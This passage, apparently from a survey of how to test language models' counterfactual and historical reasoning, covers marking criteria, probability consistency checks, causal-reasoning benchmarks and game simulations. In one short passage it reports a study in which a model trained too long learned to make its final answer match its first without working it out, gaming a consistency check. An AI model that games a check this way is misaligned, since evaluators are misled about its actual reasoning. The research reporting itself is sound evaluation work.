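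*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much expert work it takes to write good marking criteria for history. Its test, ProHist-Bench, covers China's imperial examinations, which selected officials for some 1,300 years. Six historians drew on 125 reference works to write 100 questions each, with reference answers and marking criteria. At least one other historian reviewed every question, a senior historian settled disagreements, and two senior historians then checked the whole set. The final set had 400 questions and 10,891 criteria, about 27 per question. On a sample of 50 answers, scores from the best of six candidate judge models had a correlation of 0.77 with historians' scores.

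Gao and colleagues also dropped questions where opinion was too divided to set stable criteria. A test of alternative histories can't do the same, because historians disagree about questions such as whether war would have come without the assassination in Sarajevo. Its graders would have to agree on what makes a good argument while disagreeing about the conclusion.

Law examiners have long faced this problem because many legal cases have more than one defensible solution. German courts require examiners to accept a defensible, well-argued solution even if it differs from the model answer. They also forbid counting an error twice, so if a candidate goes wrong early on, the examiner must judge the later steps by whether they follow from that early decision. A historian could apply the same rule to an essay that makes a doubtful claim that Britain would have stayed neutral in a war in 1917.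 The essay should lose marks for the claim once, and the grader should then check whether the rest is consistent with British neutrality.

Even experts who share a marking scheme often differ. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, compares the marks of ordinary and senior examiners in English school exams. According to Sherwood, in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, its charts show that about 56% of history candidates would get the grade implied by the senior examiner's marks, compared with about 96% in mathematics. Nearly all candidates in both subjects would get that grade or a neighbouring one. Sherwood calls the other grades wrong, while Rhead and colleagues point out that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark. The history exams ask about events that happened, and essays on events that did not happen are probably harder to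 mark consistently.

The usual remedy is to average several graders' marks. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean no random differences between graders, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. By the standard formula for averaging, the average of three graders would have a reliability of about 0.81.

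Building and grading the 79 history and society questions would take roughly 600 expert hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work for one person. Nagl reports that each item of a Chinese legal test, including its rubric, took about three expert hours to build. At that rate, the 79 questions would take 237 hours. Six models would produce 474 answers, and grading them would take another 356 hours if three historians each spent 15 minutes on every answer. Each new model would add nearly 60 hours. It would take less time to have historians grade a sample, use it to measure and correct the judge model's errors, and let the judge model grade the rest.

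Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, argues that the judgement of modern experts is not enough to test historical fidelity, because nobody alive experienced the world before about 1930. Graders also need to compare answers with documents from the period. For an essay on 1914, these would include what Conrad and the archduke wrote about war with Serbia.

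If the aim is only to rank models, historians could read two answers side by side and choose the better one. Nagl describes a test in which practising lawyers judged answers that researchers had deliberately produced at three levels of quality. Pairwise choices recovered the intended order almost perfectly, while rubric marks barely recovered it at all. But a preference alone would not show whether the losing essay reverted to actual history or was just less well written.

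## Checking a model's answers against one another

A tester can find some of a model's errors without a historian or an answer key by asking it several related questions about the same premise and checking whether all the answers could be right together. If they could not, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a good example. After the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb them. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles. The premise could read: "Suppose that on 22 October 1962 President Kennedy had ordered an air strike on the missile sites in Cuba instead of announcing a blockade." This premise is reasonable by the criteria described earlier, because Kennedy seriously considered the strike, but nobody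 knows what would have followed.

### Four checks

In this table, P means the probability of something under the premise.

| Check | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Whole and parts | P(A) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃), if the parts cannot overlap and together cover every form of A |
| Product rule | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) |
| Change and undoing | The answer after a change and its reversal = the answer before the change |

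The tester should ask for probabilities rather than a yes or no. On Lewis's account, "the strike would have led to war" and "the strike would not have led to war" are both false if the closest worlds where the strike happens include some with a war and some without. A model can therefore reject both statements without contradicting itself, but it is incoherent if it gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1.

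Suppose the tester asks four questions about the air strike, each in a new conversation, and gets these answers. The figures are invented.

| Event, by the end of 1962 | Probability |
|---|---|
| A violent ending: the strike leads to further fighting between American and Soviet forces | 0.30 |
| Such fighting, only in and around Cuba, with no nuclear weapons | 0.15 |
| Such fighting, spreading beyond Cuba, with no nuclear weapons | 0.12 |
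| Such fighting, with nuclear weapons | 0.14 |

The last three events cannot overlap, and any further fighting would have to be one of them, so their probabilities should add up to the probability of further fighting. They add up to 0.41, but the model gave further fighting a probability of only 0.30. That answer may be too low, or the other three too high.

One way to measure the contradiction is to treat the probabilities as the prices at which a bookmaker buys and sells tickets, each paying $1 if its event happens. A trader who buys the first ticket for $0.30 and sells the other three for a total of $0.41 makes $0.11 whatever happens. If there is further fighting, the trader collects $1 and owes $1 on exactly one of the tickets sold. If there is none, no ticket pays. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows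 one only if it is incoherent. Nobody could settle a bet on an imagined 1962, but the profit still measures the size of the contradiction.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) divides the guaranteed profit by the total amount staked. Here that gives $0.11 over four $1 tickets, or 0.0275. This is also the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent set. Raising the first probability by 0.0275 and lowering the other three by 0.0275 gives 0.3275 on both sides. So whatever the right probabilities are, at least one of the model's four answers is off by 0.0275 or more.

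The product rule gives the probability that two events both happen. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.20 to a Soviet blockade of West Berlin after the strike, and 0.25 to the use of nuclear weapons if there is such a blockade. The probability of both must then be 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the model also gives 0.05 to nuclear use without a Berlin blockade, its overall probability of nuclear use should be 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.09, but it gave 0.14.

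The wording of the "given" question matters because the product rule is about learning that something happened, not making it happen. "Suppose you also learn that the Soviets blockaded West Berlin" gives the model evidence about Soviet intentions. If the question is instead "Suppose an accident had closed the roads to West Berlin", the model gets no such evidence, so the rule need not hold.

### Unpacking

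People often fail the second check. When Tetlock and Lebow tested it on experts in 2001, the experts gave conflicting answers about the missile crisis depending on whether they were asked about its peaceful end or about other outcomes. On any given day, the chance of a peaceful end and the chance of any other end must sum to one.

Tetlock and Lebow also had experts consider the more violent endings as separate, specific scenarios instead of one broad possibility. This technique, called unpacking, raised the probabilities the experts gave, so their totals exceeded one. Each scenario seemed believable once an expert had pictured it, and the experts did not lower the probabilities of the others enough to compensate.

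The effect depended on how the experts liked to think. Those who preferred simple, settled explanations tended to dismiss alternative histories, giving them probabilities so low that there was little to inflate. Those who were more willing to imagine other outcomes were less prone to believe that history had to turn out as it did, but their probabilities were more likely to add up to more than 100%. Tetlock and Lebow therefore saw a trade-off between open-mindedness and coherence.

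The same trade-off complicates testing models. A model that gives every violent ending a probability of 0.01 can contradict itself by only a few hundredths. Testers should therefore report both how badly a model's answers conflict and how much probability it gives to the alternatives.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, looked for the human pattern in Jev, an AI system that returns a probability instead of text, and in Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. Each of 160 short texts had exactly one of three labels, and they asked about each label separately. Jev's three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than one on 159 of the 160 texts. Qwen's summed to 0.71 when they took each one from the probability it gave to "yes" as its next word.

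People usually give "either B or C" a higher probability than "not A", even when the two mean the same thing, because naming B and C brings them to mind. Jev and Qwen instead gave "not A" the higher probability, by about 0.05 and 0.06 respectively. Li and colleagues' labels described texts, so their result doesn't show how a model would respond when a war is split into named possibilities.

The size of the error also depends on how the tester obtains the probabilities. When Qwen wrote out its probabilities as numbers, the sum for a statement and its negation differed from one by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.29 when the researchers used its next-word probabilities. For Jev, the difference was 0.064. Jev gave slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, but this random variation would produce a difference of only 0.013, so most of its error was a real contradiction.

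### Forecasts that contradict each other

Nobody can mark a forecast until the event happens, just as nobody can mark an answer about a historical counterfactual. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore scored models on ten checks, including negation, the product rule and agreement between two wordings of one question. They took settled questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, generated more from news articles, and had GPT-4o write the related questions. Each model answered every question separately.

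They also measured contradictions by the profit a trader could guarantee, but with a market whose prices respond to trades. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, the score is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The score is zero when p + q = 1. It is about 0.01 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.06 for 0.89 and 0.01, although both sums are 0.10 away from 1. The second score is higher because a small change in probability matters more when an event is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Paleka and colleagues counted any score of 0.01 or more as a failure.

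OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of the questions from the forecasting sites and 52% of those from the news. It failed the product rule on 41% of the forecasting-site questions and 66% of the news questions. It failed least often on checks that only set limits, such as the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than A alone.

Newer models do much better, at least when the prompt supplies the evidence. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short invented records, such as how often each of several news sources had been right. One item asked for the probability that a textile plant would close. Other questions asked for the probability that a certain newspaper was careful, and for the probability of closure if it was careful and if it was careless. The correct answers to these combine to 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307,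 which is also the correct direct answer.

The table gives the average gap between a model's direct answer and the answer its own pieces imply. The gap is in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p) for a probability p. Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap | Clear contradiction after allowing for wording? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | Yes, but small |
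| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | Yes |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | Yes |

For the third column, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, and rewording a question moved their gaps by similar amounts. But GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, while Gemini's scattered around a different nonzero value for each question. Averaging several answers would therefore help GLM much more than Gemini. Longer reasoning on the same question did not make any model more coherent.

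The gaps were close to zero when the records stated every number and the problem was a simple calculation. They were largest when the evidence used words such as "usually" instead of numbers and the event required several linked claims to be true. Haiku's average gap on those items was 0.80. Historical questions are more like those items, since no source states how often an air strike leads to a wider war.

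Potash also tested interventions. In one item, technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from the better production line. Of the slow-charged batteries, 59.8% kept most of their capacity, but only 52.6% would have if technicians had charged every battery slowly. The models almost always distinguished the observed rate from the rate under intervention. DeepSeek and GLM each made one error, on another item of this kind, giving the observed rate when asked about an intervention. The check caught these errors because the models' answers to the smaller questions implied the right figure.

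Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models on whether a share price would rise or fall by certain amounts the next day. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked against a model's answers ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The questions covered every combination of four price ranges, so a single bad answer could conflict with many others. Adding questions about two shares together, or about several days, made the contradictions worse.

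Naming the company or adding a news headline to the prompt also made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, and irrelevant details could raise its incoherence tenfold. A tester comparing answers about Cuba should therefore repeat the premise word for word in each question and leave out unnecessary background.

### A historical election

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reports a related test, which used questions that American participants had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each participant gave 78 probabilities, such as the chance that Joe Biden would win Ohio, or that he would win Ohio and Donald Trump would win Missouri. GPT-5 answered the same questions 553 times, each time in the role of one participant, with instructions to respond as if the result were not yet known.

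| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss for two candidates in one state, which should sum to 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average miss for four joint results in two states, which should sum to 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "A and B" more likely than A or than B | 58.5% of cases | 18.8% of cases |
| "A or B" less likely than A or than B | 57.5% of cases | 18.7% of cases |

GPT-5 was far more coherent than the people, but its prompt included its seven most recent answers, so after giving Biden 45% in Ohio it could use that answer to give Trump 55%. Asking the questions in separate conversations is a harder test, because the model has to give consistent answers without seeing the others.

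In the election test, the model has to set aside something it knows but isn't given a counterfactual premise, so the test covers only part of what a historical counterfactual requires. GPT-5 doesn't seem to have just repeated the results, since it gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, by about 10 points on average, though Biden won there. It favoured the actual winner in the other five states, but most of those results were also what people expected.

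### Undoing a change

The fourth check doesn't need probabilities. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, call it double counterfactual consistency. A model answers a question, changes the question and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The score is the share of questions on which the first and third answers match, so nobody has to know the right answer to the changed question.

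Lin and colleagues tried this on six small open models, using school maths problems, competition maths and short computer programs. On the school problems, most models were right more often than they were consistent, which Lin and colleagues put down to memorised answers. On the programs, the models were generally consistent more often than right. In the failed answers they examined, the model had usually reversed the change incorrectly. One only restated the change.

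They also used the check to improve answers, by having a model try again until its first and third answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. Retrying raised most models' accuracy on maths problems with an added condition or a distracting detail, but on altered programs it helped only the Llama models and made others worse. Training a model to pass the check worked slightly better on the maths problems, but a model that Lin and colleagues trained for too long learned to make its last answer match the first without working it out.

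On historical questions, a model can pass this check by ignoring the counterfactual premise. Suppose the tester asks who became emperor of Austria-Hungary in 1916. The model should answer Karl for actual history, Franz Ferdinand if he survives Sarajevo, and Karl again when the tester undoes the change. A model that answers "Karl" all three times also passes, so the tester must also check that the second answer changes when it should.

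The third answer is also too easy if it is a fact of actual history, because the model can recall it. A better test starts inside the imagined history. The model first gives the probability of nuclear weapons being used after the air strike. The tester then adds that no Soviet nuclear warheads had reached Cuba, which should lower the probability. Withdrawing that addition should return the probability to about its original value. Lin and colleagues suggest running the three steps separately and giving each step only the previous answer, so that the model can't copy its first answer into its third.

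The tester must also fully undo the change. Adding "Kennedy then called off the strike" does not restore the original question, because the order itself could have had effects, such as alarming the Soviet Union.

### Coherent and wrong

A model can pass all of these checks and still get every answer wrong. For example, a model might ignore the air strike and answer from actual history, in which the crisis ended without a war. It would give a probability of zero to further fighting and to each of its three forms, and one to no fighting. These probabilities are consistent, but all of the answers are reversions. A model that is certain of nuclear war can be equally consistent. Probability checks test only whether a model's answers agree with each other, so a tester also needs questions with an answer key, such as who would have succeeded Franz Joseph, to test whether the answers agree with the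 premise.

A model can also pass some checks without reasoning. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the checks for negation and for agreement between wordings. The forecaster fails the check on whole and parts, because answers of 50% for each of three parts sum to 150%. Combining several kinds of check therefore makes them harder, but not impossible, to pass this way. Li and colleagues note that a model would pass all of their checks by always giving 1/3 to each of three labels and 2/3 to its negation.

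More consistent models tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared each model's contradictions with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. Over all ten checks, contradictions correlated with worse forecasts at between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Results on the product-rule check predicted accuracy well, but results on the negation check did so on only one of the two sets of questions. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy across their fifteen models, although the models' accuracy barely differed.

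Models that give more consistent forecasts also tend to be more accurate, partly because better models are better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

Contradictions within a single model are more useful. Potash found that when a model's answers clashed badly, its direct answers were on average two to five times as far from the truth as when they agreed. A tester can therefore use clashes to choose which alternative histories a historian should look at first. But when the direct answer and the pieces disagreed, Potash found that the pieces were more often closer to the truth for Gemini, and the direct answer was for Haiku and DeepSeek. So a clash doesn't show which answer to trust, and the air strike can't be replayed,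 as a game could be, to find out.

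## Tests where the right answer is known

Consistency checks can't measure a model's accuracy. Because history can't be rerun, researchers have tested accuracy on formal problems whose answers a program can calculate, simulated worlds that a computer can run more than once, and real policies whose effects economists have measured.

### Problems that a program can solve

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is a set of yes-or-no questions about very short stories. To make each one, a program chooses a small diagram of what causes what, adds probabilities, works out the answer by Pearl's rules, and writes the story and question. The set that *CRAwDAD* (2025) uses has 10,112 questions, 3,792 of them counterfactual, such as whether a student who drank coffee before an exam would have scored lower without it. Each story contains every cause and number a model needs, so CLadder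 tests reasoning, not knowledge. Some versions use absurd causes, such as ear shape affecting tar in the lungs, so that common sense doesn't help.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) lists the original scores as 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4, where guessing would score about 50%. Three years after those original scores, GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% when it could reason before answering. Clarke, Karn and colleagues reported that result in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), using 9,866 new questions they generated by rerunning Jin's program.

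Clarke and colleagues doubt that such scores show causal reasoning, because the program-generated questions contain clues to their answers. In one type, whatever the numbers in the story, the answer is always "no" if the question is whether one thing affects another, and always "yes" if it is whether the thing does *not* affect the other. To test how much such clues help, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Using only surface features, such as the length of the question, the first two probabilities and whether the word "increase" appeared, it answered 87% of the questions correctly.

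Removing the causal diagram, the background conditions or both from the questions lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing the probabilities made the answer impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Examples of CLadder questions have been public since 2023, so the models may have learned the clues in training.

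However, clues explain the scores less well for the type of question closest to history. In 960 of the new questions, events either happen or don't, and the question is whether something would have happened if an earlier event had gone differently. The random forest got 48.6% of these right, no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 got 94.0% with reasoning and 70.1% without. It may have used clues too subtle for the random forest to detect, but the ones that Clarke and colleagues identified can't account for the gap between the two models.

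*CounterBench*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues, in *CounterBench*, has only questions of this kind. There are 1,200, half with the answer "yes", and each has between five and nine events with made-up names. Here is a smaller one in the same style:

> Ziklo and Kelp together cause Blaf. Blaf causes Wimp. We observed Kelp. Would Wimp occur if not Ziklo instead of Ziklo?

Pearl's three steps give the answer:

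1. Abduction: Kelp occurred, and the words "instead of Ziklo" imply that Ziklo did too. Blaf and Wimp therefore followed.
2. Action: take Ziklo away. Kelp stays, because Ziklo is not one of its causes.
3. Prediction: Blaf needs both Ziklo and Kelp, so it does not occur, and neither does Wimp. The answer is "no".

The answer depends on the word "together". If either cause were enough on its own, Kelp would still produce Blaf, and the answer would be "yes". Levy's "powder keg" account of 1914 has the same structure, with the alliances and arms races as Kelp and the murder at Sarajevo as Ziklo. The puzzle's author can decide that both causes are necessary, but historians of 1914 have to argue about whether they were.

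### Why CounterBench scores conflict

Most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested scored close to 50%. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52.8% to 89.4% with CoIn, a prompt that led it through Pearl's steps and then had it check its work. CoIn later raised GPT-5.5's score on WhatIfBench slightly. With a different causal prompt, GPT-4o scored 75.8%, and 86% of its errors came from working through the consequences, while 12% came from misreading which event caused which.

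By 2026, the best models seemed to do well without such help. In *The Illusion of What If*, six leading models scored between 76.74% (Qwen3-Max) and 85.71% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), with GPT-5.5 at 83.57%. But Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 51.9% without reasoning and 50.3% with it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, did no better.

The two results can't both describe GPT-5.5's ability to solve these problems. Clarke and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, which would lower the score of a model that works out its answer as it writes, but GPT-5.5 also scored 50.3% when it could reason beforehand. The questions may have differed too. Four of the six scores in *The Illusion of What If* are impossible on a test of 1,200 questions (for example, 85.71% of 1,200 is 1,028.5), so those models were probably scored on fewer questions. Until someone runs both prompts on the same questions, the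 range of 77% to 86% is an uncertain estimate.

A score of 80% would also be hard to interpret, because Clarke and colleagues' random forest got 79.1% on CounterBench from surface features alone. A tester who builds a set like this should train a simple classifier on part of it and count only how far a model's score exceeds the classifier's.

### Programs with a hidden number

The Ziklo question barely tests the first of Pearl's steps, because the text already describes everything that happened. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Executable Counterfactuals* that most tests of counterfactual reasoning have this flaw. If nothing is hidden, a model can treat "what would have happened?" as a new problem with a different starting point, without inferring anything from what did happen.

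One approach uses short computer programs that contain a hidden number. For example, one program takes a number *x* and picks a whole number *r* from 2 to 8. If *x* is above 15, the output is *x* + *r* when *r* is below 5, and *x* × *r* otherwise. If *x* is 15 or less, the output is *r* − *x*. Suppose the program received 20 and returned 23. What would it have returned for 10?

With *x* = 20, small values of *r* give outputs of 22, 23 or 24, and large values give 100 or more. An output of 23 therefore means *r* was 3, so the answer is 3 − 10 = −7. Without this inference, a model can only narrow the answer to between −8 and −2.

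For some programs, several hidden numbers fit the first output. The right answer is then a list, and an exact match requires the whole list. Vashishtha and colleagues also made an easier version of each question that gives the model the hidden number. Accuracy was 25% to 40% lower on the counterfactual version than on the easier one, even for strong models of the time.

| Model | Simple branches | Longer branches | Several hidden numbers | Loops |
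|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 74.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 41.7% | 4.4% |

The models' written reasoning showed how they went wrong. Some tried every possible value, some got lost in needless sub-cases, and some assumed a value, such as *r* = 3, because the problem looked too complicated. That last mistake is also easy to make when reasoning about history, for example by assuming without evidence that the Kaiser wanted war.

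Vashishtha and colleagues then trained small models on the simple programs in two ways. Imitating a stronger model's worked answers helped on similar programs, but not on loops or on word problems with a hidden quantity, such as an unknown service fee. Rewarding correct final answers helped on all three. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's exact matches from 13.9% to 67.8% on simple branches, but only from 3.3% to 8.1% on loops. All these models are now old, so we can infer little about the newest ones from their scores, but the testing method still separates inference about the past from ordinary calculation.

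Historical counterfactuals involve more unknowns than these programs do. The hidden number can be worked out exactly from the output of 23, but the record of June 1914 tells us almost nothing about how long Franz Ferdinand would have lived. Some questions also have no definite answer even in principle. *CausalT5k* (2026) has a third label, "conditional", for counterfactuals that the stated facts leave open. A yes-or-no test would reward a model for guessing on those.

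*CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, uses text closer to ordinary prose. They wrote 2,377 very short stories with clear causes and asked models to rewrite each one with a single change. In one story, a professor has noticed that the sky is always clear after he listens to classical music in the car. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. Music would not have kept the clouds away, but when Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the story with music playing, it gave him a clear sky. In another, a surgeon sees a broken thigh bone and schedules an operation. Told to have him recommend physiotherapy instead, Claude Opus 4.7 removed the fracture so that the recommendation made sense.

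The leading models averaged 53.94%. In the surgeon story, the model reasoned backward from the change to a cause for it. Raghavan and colleagues count this as an error, although they don't explain in their instructions why the surgeon would have recommended physiotherapy.

### Counterfactual forecasts about games

Intelligence analysts often ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, to learn from a failure. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a programme called FOCUS to find methods that would make the analysts' answers more accurate. The programme had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

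*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, describes how one research team did this. Participants worked with one of five simulations: CritterWorld, Stratego, Hanabi, Pathwayz and ABStreets. Stratego is a board game in which players can't see the identity of their opponent's pieces, Hanabi is a cooperative card game, and ABStreets simulates city traffic. After training, teams of three spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions, or about 40 minutes per question. There were six questions about each of three changes to a game.

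Participants first studied what had actually happened in the game and how much outcomes usually varied. They then listed at least five causes of the outcome, with the direction and size of each one's effect, and made a forecast. Finally, they discussed their disagreements and revised their forecasts.

The published results compare ways of combining three people's forecasts. Averaging in each person's first forecast along with the final one gave the largest improvement, although the final forecast should have been better informed. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about the real course of the game made the combined forecast slightly worse, as did giving more weight to those their teammates trusted most. The differences were small (0.0066 for the best method, on a score where lower is better), and the results don't show how accurate the teams were overall. They do suggest that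 people's accuracy about what happened is a poor guide to their accuracy about what would have happened.

### Changing a saved game

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (June 2026) tested language models on questions about a simulated world. They used Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which several computer-controlled civilizations found cities, discover technologies and fight. They stopped each game at turn 60, wrote a report on its state and history, and asked models about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilization called Komi would have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

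The test allows three kinds of forecast.

| Kind of forecast | What the model estimates | How researchers find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | The chance that Komi has more than 25 cities | Play the saved game on |
| Observational | The same chance, given that Komi becomes a republic | Look at many games, and use those in which it does |
| Interventional | The same chance, if someone makes Komi a republic | Edit the saved game, then play it on |

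The last two can differ a lot. A civilization must discover a technology before it can become a republic, so civilizations that become republics on their own may already be ahead. Editing the saved game removes that advantage. The June version had no observational questions yet.

Lee and colleagues tried two interventions, making a civilization a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Each model forecast the same events twice, once without information about the change and once with it. They scored both forecasts against the outcome in the *changed* game using the Brier score, the average squared error. The "gain" is the score without the information minus the score with it.

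Suppose Komi passes 25 cities in the changed game. A model that gave this a probability of 50% beforehand has a squared error of 0.25. If it raises the probability to 55% after it is told about the republic, its squared error falls to 0.2025, a gain of 0.0475.

All nine models had a positive average gain on both interventions, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. On average, they did better by taking the change into account than they would have by ignoring it. The gains are modest, though, and a forecast can improve and still be poor. On the ordinary questions, the models' average errors ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and always forecasting 50% would give an average error of 0.25.

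A model might also shift its forecasts just because a question begins with "if". To check, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, a condition that changed nothing. Its error was 0.165, compared with 0.169 with no condition and 0.360 with the real republic condition.

The Brier score of 0.360 is worse than 0.165, since a higher score means more error, and Lee and colleagues write that the real condition sharply worsened performance. They don't specify which game they scored these forecasts against. If it was the original game, a high error is natural, because Opus 4.5 was forecasting a world with a republic and was scored against one without. The score would then show that the model reacted to the condition, but not whether it reacted correctly. If it was the changed game, the information made the forecasts worse, which is the opposite of what happened with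 the nine models. Either way, the control shows only that the model responded to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if".

### A thousand replays

The June results also depend on luck, because each forecast was scored against a single continuation of the game. A forecaster who correctly gives something a 90% chance will still look wrong one time in ten. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026), a follow-up under the same name, removed most of this luck by continuing each saved world 1,000 times with different random events. If Komi passes 25 cities in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, the right answer is 30%, and a model that forecasts 50% has a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04.

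They tested 24 models on three simulators. In Freeciv, they asked the observational questions that the first version lacked. A model made a forecast, learned one true fact about what happened after turn 60, and forecast again. Where the fact mattered, models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they misjudged how much to change them. On average, their second forecasts were no better than their first. No model did better than ignoring the fact and using the average frequency of the event in other games.

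The models did better at forecasting an epidemic that Starsim simulated among 5,000 people. They read a report on the first 20 days, then learned that on day 21 a quarter, half or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine that cuts the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. They had to forecast the number of new infections by day 40 or day 60. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and models with higher general ability were usually more accurate.

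One likely reason for the difference is that epidemics follow a few rules that textbooks explain, and the report gave the main numbers. Even so, only 7 of the 24 models beat the textbook equations when there was no vaccine. A Freeciv game depends on hundreds of interacting rules and five competing players, so it is a better analogy for a diplomatic crisis.

The third simulator, Micropolis, is a version of *SimCity*, and Lee and colleagues used it to study rare events such as disasters. All 24 models overestimated how likely these were. The events happened in about 1.5% of replays on average, but each model's average forecast was between 5% and 30%. Stronger models overestimated less. This overestimation is a reason to distrust a model that gives a 14% chance to nuclear war after an air strike on Cuba, even if its other probabilities are consistent with that figure.

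The models see the world only up to the point of change and are asked what *will* happen if something changes, so these questions are not quite historical counterfactuals. A historian also knows what actually followed, which is useful evidence but can tempt them to assume that events would have returned to their actual course. The people in FOCUS knew how their games had actually gone.

A tester could build a test with known answers in the strategy game Freeciv. The model would read the record of a game up to turn 210, then answer questions about what would have happened if the Komi civilization had become a republic at turn 60. To get the right answers, the tester would make that change in the turn-60 save and play the game on from there 1,000 times. Suppose Komi ended the original game with 40 cities but averages 25 in the replays. A forecast of 38 would suggest that the model is relying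 too much on the actual outcome. Some reliance is reasonable, since 40 cities is evidence that Komi had good land, which it keeps in the replays. The tester can use the replay average to judge how much is reasonable.

### Policies that economists have measured

Economists can't rerun history, but they can sometimes estimate what would have happened under a different policy. If some places adopt a policy and similar places don't, economists can use the change in the second group to estimate what would have happened in the first without it. Sometimes a lottery decides who gets a benefit, which makes the comparison more reliable.

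Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, collected 40 policies and events that economists and other social scientists had studied in such ways, from a minimum wage rise in New Jersey to the reunification of Germany. GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered questions about them. Each model answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, and 79.6% of the 8,000 answers were correct.

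That average combines two question formats. In 14 cases, the models had to say yes or no to a claim, such as that the minimum wage rise reduced employment. They got 98.7% of these right, but the correct answer to all 14 is "no", so a model that always said "no" would have scored 100%. In the other 26, the models had to choose whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy, and they got 69.3% right.

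The two hardest cases were fines at daycare centres in Israel (39%) and American laws that let people carry concealed handguns (38%). After the daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about being late, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. The research Yanjie He relies on also found that the handgun laws increased violent crime, though the dispute over them continues.

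These low figures are averages over all four models and all five prompts. Accuracy on two-sided questions fell from 72% with a plain question to 34.2% when the prompt included the claim that some analysts believed the policy had no effect. Difficulty with the counterintuitive two-sided cases also varied by model. Across all the prompts, GPT-5.2 scored 94.5% on these cases and GPT-4.1 scored 43.2%.

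### Why reasoning helps less when the truth is surprising

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on two-sided questions from 72% to 93.1%. Accuracy rose 26.7 points when the true effect was the one most people would expect, but only 13.8 points when it was counterintuitive. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rose by a factor of about 17 in the obvious cases and about 5 in the counterintuitive ones.

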